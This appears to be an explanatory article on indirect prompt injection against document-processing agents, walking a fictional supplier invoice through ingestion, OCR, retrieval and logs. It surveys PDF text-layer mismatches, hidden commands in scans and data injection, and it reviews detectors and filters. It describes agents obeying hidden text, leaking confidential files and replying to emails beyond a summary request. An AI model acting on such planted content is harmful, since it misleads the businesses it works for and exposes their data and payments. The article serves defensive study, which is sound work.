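# Injected instructions in document-processing agents: PDFs, scans, metadata, emails, API responses, retrieved documents and logs

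## How a document-processing agent turns files into actions

A document-processing agent is software, built around a large language model, that reads business documents and acts on them. It might answer a customer's email, correct an address in a database or prepare a payment. Microsoft, for example, offers an agent that monitors a mailbox for suppliers' invoices and turns them into draft entries in a company's accounts.

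Much of what such an agent reads comes from people outside the company, which creates a security problem called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants text in content that a model reads while working for someone else, to make the model do what the attacker wants. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. Its examples of the damage include an agent leaking its user's sensitive data or downloading and running malicious code.

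### An invoice's path through the agent

Suppose a furniture maker's wood supplier, Harrow Timber, emails it a PDF invoice for £4,200. The furniture maker's accounts-payable agent, which handles its bills, picks up the invoice. Both companies are invented, but most of the steps in this example follow Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the documentation for the agent in its accounting software, Business Central.

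The email arrives in a shared mailbox. Harrow, or someone pretending to be Harrow, wrote the sender's display name, the subject line, the message, the attachment and the attachment's file name. Microsoft's agent processes any email with a PDF attached that reaches its mailbox. Microsoft therefore recommends not giving suppliers the address and having employees forward the invoices, so that a person has the first chance to spot a fraud. But forwarding doesn't change the PDF, and the email the agent receives now comes from a colleague.

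Next, software called the ingestion path converts the PDF into a form the model can process. A PDF often has a text layer, which is machine-readable text stored in the file separately from the page shown on screen, and the software can copy it. The software can also use optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text. Some agents do neither and pass the page image to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as words. Microsoft's agent sends the PDF to an OCR service that extracts the amounts, dates, line items and supplier details. Apart from recognition errors, whoever made the file supplied all of that information, along with much of the file's metadata, such as its author and title.

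The agent now has the supplier's name and tax number, and needs to check whether the company already has a record of this supplier. It sends a request through an API, an interface that lets one program get data from another, and receives Harrow's record with an address, a bank account and payment terms. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, that product matches suppliers on government registration numbers and on similar names and addresses. If those fail, it uses an AI search of the supplier list and past transactions.

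Part of the supplier record may be Harrow's words rather than the company's. When Microsoft's agent finds no matching supplier, a supervisor can tell it to create one, and it fills in as many fields as it can from the OCR output. An outsider's text can therefore come back months later as a line in an internal database. But a new supplier record stays blocked until a person approves it, which usually involves a phone call to the supplier's finance department.

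The agent checks the payment policy for the rules on when to pay and who must approve. It finds the relevant passages by retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and adding the results to what the model reads. The finance team presumably wrote the policy, but anyone who can edit the shared folder could have changed it since. In a January post on protecting agents while they run, Microsoft (2026) describes a similar case in which an insider edits a shared document. The agent later reads the document, opens a confidential file the insider has no right to see, and tries to email the contents out.

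All this material goes into the context, which is the full input the model uses to decide what to do next. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the context into instructions and agent data. The instructions are the system prompt, where the developer describes the agent's job and tools, and the user's request, which here is a clerk's standing order to process incoming invoices. The agent data is everything the agent has collected while working, including Harrow's email, the supplier record and the policy. Labels and punctuation separate the items.

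The model uses the context to produce either a final answer or a request to use a tool, which is a function such as a database query, an email sender or a payment queue. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends it all back to the model, repeating until the job is done. For Harrow's invoice, the agent might create a draft bill, queue £4,200 for payment in thirty days and email an acknowledgement. Microsoft's own product stops earlier, at a draft that a person must approve.

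If the accounting system rejects an entry, its error message also enters the context, and Microsoft's agent uses such messages to try to correct its input. The company's software generates the message, but the message may include the rejected value, which may have come from the invoice.

The log entry comes last. Microsoft's agent keeps a timeline of every step for people to inspect. The company's software again writes the entry, but other people wrote the supplier names and subject lines in it. If another agent later reads the log to look for faults, Harrow's words reach a second model.

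Each of these routes, from the page image to the log line, is a channel. Content tends to lose its provenance along the way, meaning the record of where it came from and who could have written it.

### Why the model has no wall between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, after the language programmers use to write queries. Suppose a careless programmer writes the supplier lookup so that it pastes the tax number from the invoice straight into the text of its database query. If the "number" contains a database command, the database may run it.

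Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the tax number and supplies the number separately. The database parses the command without using the value, so whatever text the value contains, the database only compares it with other tax numbers.

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with no separate place for data, and predicts what comes next. The system prompt, the clerk's request and Harrow's invoice are all tokens in that sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is therefore misleading, because it suggests that a similar fix exists. The article instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused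 deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Here, the privilege is queuing payments at the furniture maker, which the agent can do and Harrow cannot.

Developers use tags to mark which parts of the context come from the user and which come from a tool, and models are trained to give the user's words more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these tags work in several models. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity alone. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested text written the way users write but tagged as tool output. In one model, the style of the text outweighed its tag, and the classifier scored it as 88 percent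 user and 9 percent tool.

They also tried 1,000 times to make an agent leak data. The attack worked in 2 percent of the attempts where the model's internal activity showed the least confusion of this kind, and in 70 percent of those where it showed the most.

Tags and training can still help. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded no more than 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26 percent of attempts. They attribute that resistance mainly to the models having learned what common attacks look like, and point out that attackers who adapt still get through. Training makes injections less likely to succeed, but so far nothing inside a language model provides the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

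### Commands, false facts and ordinary requests

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people assumed the attacker was the chatbot's user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first full statement of indirect prompt injection, in which the prompt comes from someone else. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They listed web pages, emails, personal files and images among the possible routes, and noted that an email assistant able to both read and send messages could pass an injection on to other people.

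Most research since then has dealt with instruction injection, in which the model treats outside content as a command. For example, Harrow's invoice might include an instruction for any software that reads it to mark the invoice as urgent. The agent would then mark it as urgent, even though nobody at the furniture maker wants this.

In data injection, the model treats outside content as trusted fact. Suppose instead that a note on the invoice looks like part of the furniture maker's own supplier record and gives the payment terms as ten days, when the real record says thirty. The agent does the job the clerk gave it, but schedules the payment twenty days early. A defence that looks for commands would miss the note because it contains none. Choi and colleagues, who formally defined data injection, found that most existing defences did not reliably stop it.

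Business mail blurs even this distinction, because an invoice is itself a request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The text of the email is unobjectionable, so whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the approval happened.

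One test used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed by a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other merely invited a reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B should have sent nothing, but it replied to 54 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 50 percent of those that didn't. The false claim therefore made little difference, and the main problem was that the agent was too ready to act on any request it read. The exact figures matter less than this pattern, because Llama 3.3 is well behind today's best models and the system prompt allowed the agent to act when that seemed appropriate.

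Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can fix this. An agent that ignores every claim in an email will ignore true ones too, since suppliers do sometimes change banks, and one that accepts claims of a certain kind will accept forgeries of that kind. The argument is strongest when the email is the agent's only evidence. A phone call to a number already on file gives the agent or its supervisor other evidence.

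### What the attacker controls, and what it takes to do harm

Researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. In the most common one, which Choi and colleagues adopt, the attacker can write content that the agent will later retrieve, such as an email or a comment on a web page, but cannot tamper with the agent, the system prompt or the user's request. The model also assumes that the tools are not compromised and work as intended. In the running example, the attacker can only send the furniture maker an invoice, which almost anyone with an email account could do.

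Some attackers start with more access than the usual threat model assumes, such as the insider who edits the payment policy. Microsoft (2026) describes another in a June post about a finance team whose invoice agent uses an outside service to check bank details. A developer at the service changes the tool's description, which the agent reads to learn how to call the tool, and the agent begins sending unpaid-invoice data along with its routine checks. Results obtained under the usual threat model don't cover this case because the tool itself is malicious.

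Whoever the attacker is, an injection does harm only if three conditions hold:

1. An outsider can write to a channel.
2. What the outsider writes reaches the context.
3. The agent can do something that matters.

The attack fails if any one of these conditions is missing, so it helps to check them separately. Keeping the invoice mailbox private makes the first condition harder to meet. An input filter, which checks content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, targets the second.

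The third depends on the agent's tools. According to Microsoft, an injection can bias a summariser's output, but it can also trigger an action when the target is an agent. The invoice agent in Microsoft's January post could search company files and email whoever had written in, and together these abilities were enough to leak information outside the company.

It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, again put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, although SC Media noted that reported incidents are few. "Excessive agency", which roughly means that an AI system has more power to act than is safe, rose to third. In OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, called excessive agency the risk on which expert opinion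 and the incident record agree most clearly. He advised organizations to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Limiting an agent's powers does this regardless of which channel the injection came through.

Having a person approve each action weakens the third condition without removing it. Microsoft says its payables agent only creates drafts and never posts an invoice without human approval. It also says its testing included malicious invoice content, but gives no results. A busy clerk may still approve a draft with the wrong payment date. The agent doesn't support matching invoices to purchase orders or detecting anomalies, so catching errors depends largely on the clerk.

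### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers who test agents for injection nearly always report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. This rate depends as much on the test as on the agent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Its examples come from jailbreaking, where users try to talk a model into breaking its own rules, but the same arithmetic applies to injected instructions. Many studies allow several attempts at each goal and measure the share of goals reached. If one attempt works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1 percent of the time therefore has a 63 percent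 chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and 100 is the number of emails Microsoft's payables agent will process in a day.

In one published comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89 percent, against 31 percent for an older one, but the new method had 392 responses per goal to choose from while the older one had only one.

A person, or more often another model, must also judge whether each attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which attacks succeed half the time. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each system measures success rates of 60 and 46 percent. This can happen when the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. If it correctly identifies 90 percent of the successful attacks on the first system but also counts 30 percent of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 60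 percent. If those figures are 76 and 16 percent for the second system, the measured rate is 46 percent. Invoice tests can avoid some of these errors by checking whether the payment is in the queue.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the effort behind them. NIST found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when testers developed new attacks for that model. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of an email assistant, fixed attacks worked less than 1 percent of the time, while attacks revised in response to the assistant's behaviour worked 96.7 percent of the time.

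An attack success rate of 2 percent in one study and 40 percent in another doesn't show that the first agent is safer, or that PDFs are a safer channel than emails. The attackers in the first study may have had only one try with last year's methods, or a harder goal. Comparisons are most meaningful within a single test, where the same attackers had the same number of tries at the same goals and only the agent, the channel or the defence differed.

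## PDF text that differs from the page a person sees

A PDF's text layer can contain text that software can read but a person looking at the page cannot see. In November, James Howard gave an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. Both assistants got the mathematics right, but with one version of the file they also solved a sixth problem that was only in the text layer (Howard, 2026, *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*).

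Howard also hid other passages in the text layer. One asked the assistant to identify its maker and version, another asked for a cryptographic signature, and a third was meant to make it repeat a line from *The Shining*. Neither answer sheet shows signs that the assistants complied with these. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as part of the document rather than as instructions. Claude pointed out that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included the answer for completeness.

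Both assistants noticed the mismatch and resisted the obvious commands, but they still solved the extra problem in the hidden text. It looked like all the others, and Howard had asked them to solve the problems. On Harrow's invoice, the equivalent would be a hidden line item that the agent adds to the bill and the clerk never sees. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

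### Why a PDF holds two versions of its text

A PDF is mostly a set of drawing instructions. The file stores a code for each character, and to show the page, a viewer looks up each code in a font and draws the shape it finds there. Software that extracts text ignores the shapes and uses separate information in the file to work out which letter each code stands for.

The format includes this separate information so that readers can search a document, copy a passage or listen to it through a screen reader, even when the font numbers its characters in an unusual way. But nothing in the PDF standard requires the extracted text to match the page. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the standard predates language models, and that the companies now feeding PDFs to them don't enforce a match either.

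A person who copies a paragraph from a PDF and gets gibberish will notice the problem. But the user of a document-processing agent usually never sees the extracted text, so nobody is in a position to notice that it differs from the page.

Well before prompt injection was a concern, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, made PDFs that looked normal to people but gave different text to online services. Academic conferences use software to match papers with reviewers, and an author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by changing its underlying text. The researchers also got plagiarised papers past Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, and got search engines to list documents under words unrelated to the visible text.

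Markwood and colleagues submitted five disguised papers to four search engines. The disguise worked on Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo but failed on Google. The vulnerable services copied text straight from the file because running OCR on every page took too much computing power. Markwood and colleagues proposed a less demanding check that runs OCR once on each character in the file's fonts, which means reading between 100 and 2,000 characters instead of the 50,000 or more in a full paper. If a character looks like one letter but the file encodes it as another, the software can flag it.

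In 2017, a mismatch between a PDF's text and its visible page led to a misfiled paper or a strange search result. An agent that reads such a file may then change a record or queue a payment.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu and Ming tried to count the ways a PDF's extracted text can differ from the visible page. They used a language model to go through a machine-readable description of the PDF format and suggest places where programs might interpret a file differently. They turned the suggestions into 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF software. In 72 groups, different programs extracted different text. After merging groups with the same cause and dropping any where the page's appearance was inconsistent, they had 25 distinct mismatches. Fourteen of these had no close counterpart in earlier work on PDFs and language models. They don't claim to have found every mismatch.

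The 25 fall into four families:

- **Replaced text.** The page shows one thing and the file declares that it reads as another. A total of £4,200 on the page could reach the agent as a different number.
- **Hidden text.** The file contains words that the viewer never visibly draws but that extraction software still picks up. Howard's sixth problem belongs here.
- **Changed reading order.** Every word is visible, but the software extracts the words in a different order from the one a person would follow. In a table with several columns, a price could end up next to the wrong item.
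- **Misread fonts.** The page looks right, but the file lacks some of the information needed to identify the letters, so the software guesses. Different programs guess differently and may return the wrong letters, meaningless symbols or nothing at all.

Hidden text is the best known of these mismatches and accounts for 11 of the 25. A filter that looks for hidden words will miss the other 14. When the file replaces visible text or the software scrambles its order, everything the attacker used is either visible on the page or not a separate piece of text.

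Mismatches also occur in harmless files. A searchable scan, for example, usually has an invisible text layer behind the image, so finding hidden text in a PDF doesn't show that anyone is attacking.

### Testing the mismatches on real software

Liu and Ming first tested 16 processing stacks, the programs and services that turn a PDF into text. Ten of them can also draw the page, so each one's extracted text could be strictly compared with its own drawing of the page. Each of the 25 mismatches worked on at least one stack, and every stack had some. Adobe Acrobat did best of the ten, with 9 mismatches, although in some of the other cases it

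failed to export any text rather than reading it correctly. PDFium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, had 22.

The six stacks that only produce text did no better as a group. LlamaParse, which is built for language models, let through 10 of the 25, and PyPDF, a popular free library, let through 20.

They then tested seven commercial AI services through their APIs in March 2026. Four came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-Long). The models had to summarise a short news article in one task and answer a question using only the document in the other. The attack succeeded if the summary reported a claim that wasn't on the page, or if the model took its answer from the extracted text when the answer on the page was different. A summary that only warned about hidden text didn't count as a success.

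The planted content was all harmless and contained no commands, so this was a test of data injection. Liu and Ming deliberately left open whether a model would obey an instruction delivered the same way.

Every service was exposed to some of the 25 mismatches, ranging from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. An attacker needs only one mismatch that works, so a service exposed to 12 may not be much safer than one exposed to 21.

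A mismatch counted if it worked in just one of ten tries. This rule favored the attacker, but it made little difference here. Across both tasks, 169 combinations of mismatch, service and task worked at least once, and 161 of them worked at least eight times out of ten. Most of the combinations that worked fewer than eight times never worked at all. Each service seems to treat a given mismatch the same way nearly every time, either passing it on to the model or dropping it. Ten tries are still too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 94 percent.

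Models sometimes make things up, so some of the false claims could have been ordinary errors. To check, Liu and Ming removed the mismatch from every test file, kept the visible page and the request the same, and ran the tests again. In 1,260 control runs, no model produced the false claim or answer.

In *MALDOC*, Shekhar, Bordoloi and colleagues tested simulated document-processing agents that could use tools for jobs such as logging data and deciding whether someone was eligible for a service. They altered finance, healthcare and education documents without changing how the pages looked. People who compared 30 pairs of original and altered pages judged that 97 percent of the pairs had no visible difference.

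With the original documents, the agents called the wrong tool or recorded the wrong data in 5 to 9 percent of runs, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With the altered documents, they did so in 81 to 94 percent. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the alterations targeted the fields each agent most depended on. Even so, the results show that a mismatch in the file can change what an agent does.

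### Exposure follows the ingestion path

Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were all exposed to the same 15 mismatches, even though they differ considerably in ability. Liu and Ming conclude that the shared software that prepares PDFs for these models matters more than the models themselves.

OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were each exposed to 21 mismatches, and GPT-5.5 to 18. The three that disappeared were closely related ways of hiding text, so the change looks more like a new filter than a general improvement in reading PDFs. When Liu and Ming used GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of OpenAI's own API, it was exposed to only 17 mismatches, and the four that disappeared included the same three. The model was nominally the same, so Azure most likely processes the file differently. Changing the cloud provider doesn't always reduce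 the count, though. Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 mismatches through both Anthropic's API and Amazon's Bedrock service.

A company's chat website may also process a file differently from its API. Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 mismatches through the API and 19 on the web, and Grok 4.2's count rose from 17 to 18. GPT-5.4's count fell from 21 to 19, Kimi's and Qwen's fell by three or four, and GLM-5.1's stayed at 14. Qwen's website used a different model from its API, so that comparison is looser. Gemini 3 changed the most, from 12 mismatches through the API to none on the web. A developer who tests a suspicious invoice in a chat window therefore learns very little about how an agent built on the API will handle it.

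Running the model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem either. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing this, extract the text before passing it to the model. Liu and Ming inspected the model's context directly and found the false content there for 16 mismatches in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Each program was unaffected by some of the text replacements, but only because its extraction software doesn't support the accessibility feature they rely on.

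Most of these models can look at images, but seeing the page doesn't protect them. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *File inputs*, the API sends a vision model both the page images and the extracted text. Developers can change how much detail the images contain, but the API sends the text at any setting. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same combination of image and text for each page. Google's developer guide, *Document understanding*, says Gemini uses "native vision" that goes beyond text extraction, yet 12 mismatches still worked through its API in March.

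A model that gets both versions may notice the conflict, as the assistants did with Howard's quiz. But they still solved the extra problem, and in Liu and Ming's tests, models that received the false text usually treated it as an ordinary part of the document.

Sometimes the model has no page image to compare with the extracted text. Through Bedrock's Converse interface, Claude receives only the extracted text unless the developer turns on citations, a feature that links an answer to passages in the source. Anthropic mentions this mainly to explain why Claude might fail to see a chart, but it also means that a setting with no obvious connection to security determines whether Claude can see the page.

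Companies that sell these services don't always reveal how they process a PDF, but a customer can learn something by testing. Each program makes characteristic mistakes, so Liu and Ming built a four-page test file, containing only harmless markers, that told all 16 stacks apart. On a live service, the same test roughly indicates the kind of software used, but not its name or version. That may still be more reliable than what the service reports about itself. In one test, Kimi's website listed a particular PDF library as the one in use, but its answer was inconsistent with that library's output.

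Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper. The companies may have changed their software since March, and all seven models are now behind the newest ones. A newer model alone isn't enough to show whether the weakness remains, because the weakness is largely in software that a company can update or leave unchanged at any time.

### Filters, page images and a file scanner

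One defence is to strip out hidden text before the model reads it. OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in Liu and Ming's tests that advertised filters for injected text. In the setup they tested, it let through eight of the 11 kinds of hidden text. It also let through one kind of replaced text and two kinds of changed reading order, which its filters weren't designed to catch.

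Kimi's service also appeared to filter hidden text. It kept most of this text out of summaries but let much of it into answers to questions, so a customer who tested only summaries would have overestimated how well the filter worked.

A more thorough approach is to ignore the text layer, convert each page into an image and give the model only that image. Text that nobody can see then never reaches the model. Changes to the reading order and misread fonts have no effect either, because the model receives the same page a person sees. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against these mismatches, provided a company applies it to every file.

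Gemini's website seems to have handled short documents this way, which would explain why none of the 25 mismatches got through. When Liu and Ming padded the documents with ordinary pages to make them much longer, 21 of the 25 got through, and the website gave no sign that anything had changed. They suspect that it switches to extracted text on long files to save money, but they could observe only the results, not the software.

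Using the text layer alone would save considerably on tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens on Bedrock as text alone and about 7,000 as text and images together. Cost was also the reason the services in the 2017 study avoided OCR. For an agent that handles invoices of a page or two, the extra expense may be easy to justify, but someone has to make sure the agent doesn't go back to the text layer when a supplier sends a long statement. An agent that reads from images may also still follow instructions that are visible on the page.

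Liu and Ming's defence is a scanner that examines a file's structure without rendering it. It looks for features that could make the text differ from the visible page, whatever the text says. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file on average, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering the pages and running OCR. The scanner flagged all 25 test files, but this is a weak test because Liu and Ming wrote its rules with those 25 mismatches in mind. It missed two of seven sample files from another toolkit because it doesn't check document properties or invisible characters.

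They also ran the scanner on two large collections of ordinary files, 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers:

| Kind of mismatch | Mismatches in the study | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 11 | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Changed reading order | 3 | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Misread fonts | 8 | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The font rule flagged academic papers about 28 times as often as web PDFs. Liu and Ming examined 30 of the flagged papers, chosen at random, and all were harmless, though software might still misread them. Most came from TeX, typesetting software that many scientists use, which often leaves out information that extraction software needs.

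The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2027 security conference were also concerned that the scanner's rules are rigid, so a company can't adjust its sensitivity, and that a flagged file isn't necessarily dangerous. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer look rather than to block them.

### Comparing the text with the page

One way to find hidden text is to render the page as an image, read it with OCR and compare the result with the extracted text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool built on this principle. The comparison doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the text, so nobody needs to keep a list of tricks up to date.

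PhantomLint first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble injected instructions, using a short list of examples and a small model that recognises similar wording. It then renders the part of the page where each match should appear and runs OCR on the image. If OCR doesn't find the words, the tool reports them as hidden, so a paper about prompt injection that prints example attacks in plain view passes this check. Checking only the matches reduces the amount of OCR, but the tool still took an average of 68 seconds per academic paper on a 2021 laptop.

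Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted in 2025 by ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all false alarms, for a false-alarm rate of 0.092 percent. Murray also collected 119 real documents containing instructions for language models, which were hidden in 113 and visible in six. PhantomLint flagged all 113 and correctly did not flag the other six.

Those 113 documents are also evidence of what people hide in files outside the laboratory. There were 65 CVs, 42 academic preprints or their web pages, three blog posts, two theses and a book chapter. Nearly all the CVs contained instructions to recommend the candidate, and many of the papers contained instructions to give a good review. One paper instead had an instruction to include a telltale phrase, so that its authors could catch reviewers who had used AI. None of the documents was an invoice, but Murray wasn't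 looking for invoices, and people don't usually publish them on the web.

PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it sounds, because the test was full of the wording the tool detects best. Murray found many of the documents by searching Google for phrases common in hidden instructions, and some of those phrases are also on PhantomLint's own list.

Shekhar and colleagues got much worse results when they ran PhantomLint on their altered documents. It flagged 28 percent of the files with hidden text, 15 percent of those with visual overlays and 10 percent of those with altered fonts. They don't analyse why, but the tool's first stage is a likely cause. Their alterations often changed facts in the document, and a false account number doesn't resemble an instruction. If the first stage finds nothing suspicious, the tool never makes the comparison that would reveal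 the difference.

Leaving out the first stage would deal with that, but it would require more OCR and produce many more differences to explain. OCR misreads small print and accented letters, and a PDF may contain invisible text for good reasons. Liu and Ming suggest this kind of full comparison as a longer-term defence, but note that the software would have to distinguish which differences are legitimate. The comparison is easier for an invoice agent than for a general-purpose tool, because only a few fields could cause much damage if they were wrong. The agent could require the amount, bank account and due date on the page to match those in the PDF's text, and tolerate differences elsewhere.

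### What a false-alarm rate means for a mailbox

Another way to catch hidden instructions is to train a classifier on examples. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs to train such a classifier, starting from 4,983 base documents that included invoices, memos and forms. About a third of the PDFs contained a hidden instruction. Some of the clean ones were made from the same base documents as the injected ones, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising a layout.

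The paper's best detector used both the file's structure and its extracted text. In a test on 2,919 PDFs made from base documents it hadn't seen in training, it caught 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean ones. Its F1 score was 0.960. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall, the share of injected files that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

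PromptGuard, a filter from Meta that examines text for injected instructions, missed about three-quarters of the injected files in the test (recall 0.252). It received only the extracted text, as it would in many real systems. Once software has reduced a PDF to plain text, a filter can no longer tell that a sentence was invisible on the page, which may be the most suspicious thing about it. The file's structure wasn't enough by itself either. The better of two models that used only structure had an F1 score of 0.651.

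Thienpreecha and Subramanian doubted a simple text classifier's perfect score, so they checked which words it relied on. They found markers that their own software had added to the injected files. They had removed such markers from the text they gave the main detector. A company that compares products on a synthetic benchmark without doing this check could end up buying the worst one.

The main detector was also much less reliable on some attacks it hadn't trained on. In one test, Thienpreecha and Subramanian withheld a whole family of hiding methods during training. The detector then scored injected files higher than their clean counterparts only 42.4 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. It did well on several other families, but attackers can choose their methods, so the worst result deserves more attention than the average. The researchers didn't test attackers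 who adapt to the detector, and they don't claim that it works on real-world files in general.

Even if the detector performed just as well on real invoices, it would wrongly flag 4.0 percent of clean files (78 in 1,946). If, for illustration, one invoice in 10,000 contained a hidden instruction, the detector would almost certainly catch it, but would also flag about 400 of the 9,999 clean invoices.

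The share of a detector's alarms that are correct is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of files that are injected, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the test, a third of the files were injected, and about 93 percent of alarms were correct. If one file in 10,000 were injected, about 0.25 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The 4.0 percent rate was measured on synthetic, one-page files, and the rate for real suppliers' invoices could be much higher or lower. The rate for Liu and Ming's font rule varied widely between collections of ordinary documents. PhantomLint's rate of 0.092 percent would mean about nine false alarms for each injected invoice, but it was measured on academic papers. A tool that looks for familiar instructions may also miss the attack.

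Whether 400 false alarms are too many depends on how fast they arrive and how long each one takes to check. If the furniture maker receives 100 invoices a day, it would get about four false alarms a day and one real attack every 100 days. A clerk could check four invoices a day. A company with 10,000 invoices a day would have 400 to check, and its staff would probably soon approve them without looking. In either company, the person checking needs to see the extracted text next to the page, because the page of an injected invoice will look normal.

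## Scanned pages, photographs and text recognition

Some suppliers still print an invoice and scan it, and a delivery driver may photograph a signed note. The agent then receives a picture, and if the file has a text layer, scanning software probably added it. A company can run OCR on the picture and give the model the resulting text, or give the picture itself to a vision-language model. Each method loses different information about the page, and the choice can affect whether the model obeys a command printed on the page.

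### From picture to model

In traditional OCR, one component finds the areas of the page that contain text, another recognises the characters in each area, and a third assembles the results. According to *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), these pipelines return the text with each piece's coordinates on the page.

The coordinates often aren't passed to the model, which receives only plain text. That text doesn't show whether a number came from an invoice's totals box or was scribbled in the margin, whether someone crossed out a price, or whether a sentence was in tiny grey print at the foot of the page. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) lists layout, font styles, logos and table structures among the things that plain text often loses, and notes that any OCR mistakes are also passed on to the model.

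The source of the text can also become unclear. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting fields from documents that places the OCR output in the user's message, marked only by the label "OCR". The model may then treat instructions written by a stranger as if they came from the user.

A vision-language model works from the image without first producing a transcript. An encoder turns the image into numerical units called visual tokens, and another component converts these into a form the language model can use. The language model then generates its answer from them and the typed request. The model can detect the crossed-out price and the note in the margin, but unless someone asks for a transcript, the company has no text of the page to search, log or filter. Li and colleagues report that general-purpose models are still weak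 at locating text on a page, so it may also be hard to check where an answer came from.

Reading this way can also introduce plausible errors. When the image is unclear or the layout unfamiliar, the model may fall back on what documents usually contain. Li and colleagues cite evaluations that found invented text, extra table rows and missing text. The open document-reading model olmOCR 2 made up text when given blank pages because a bug had kept such pages out of its training data. The problem did not show up in its benchmark scores.

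*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests whether models given document images of altered text transcribe the altered words or restore the originals. Traditional OCR makes almost no predictions about wording, so it is unlikely to "correct" an odd phrase.

In practice the two routes overlap. Many current OCR systems are small vision-language models that write out the page as formatted text. Some pipelines also supply both the OCR text and the image. The delivery-note prompt in *OCR or Not?* (2026) gives the model the text followed by the image, so an injected sentence on the note could reach the model twice.

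### Words that a text filter never receives

Suppose Harrow's email says only "Invoice attached", and the attachment is a scan with a command printed under the total. An input filter that checks typed text will find nothing wrong with the email. If a vision-language model then reads the scan directly, the command enters the context without passing through the filter.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector did well on most synthetic PDFs, but they did not include scanned images in their tests. They write that a detector that examines only embedded text may miss words in the page image, while one that relies on OCR may miss text hidden in the file.

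The models themselves can usually read such words. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers overlaid instructions on images and asked models to report them. Most models detected more than 80 percent of the instructions.

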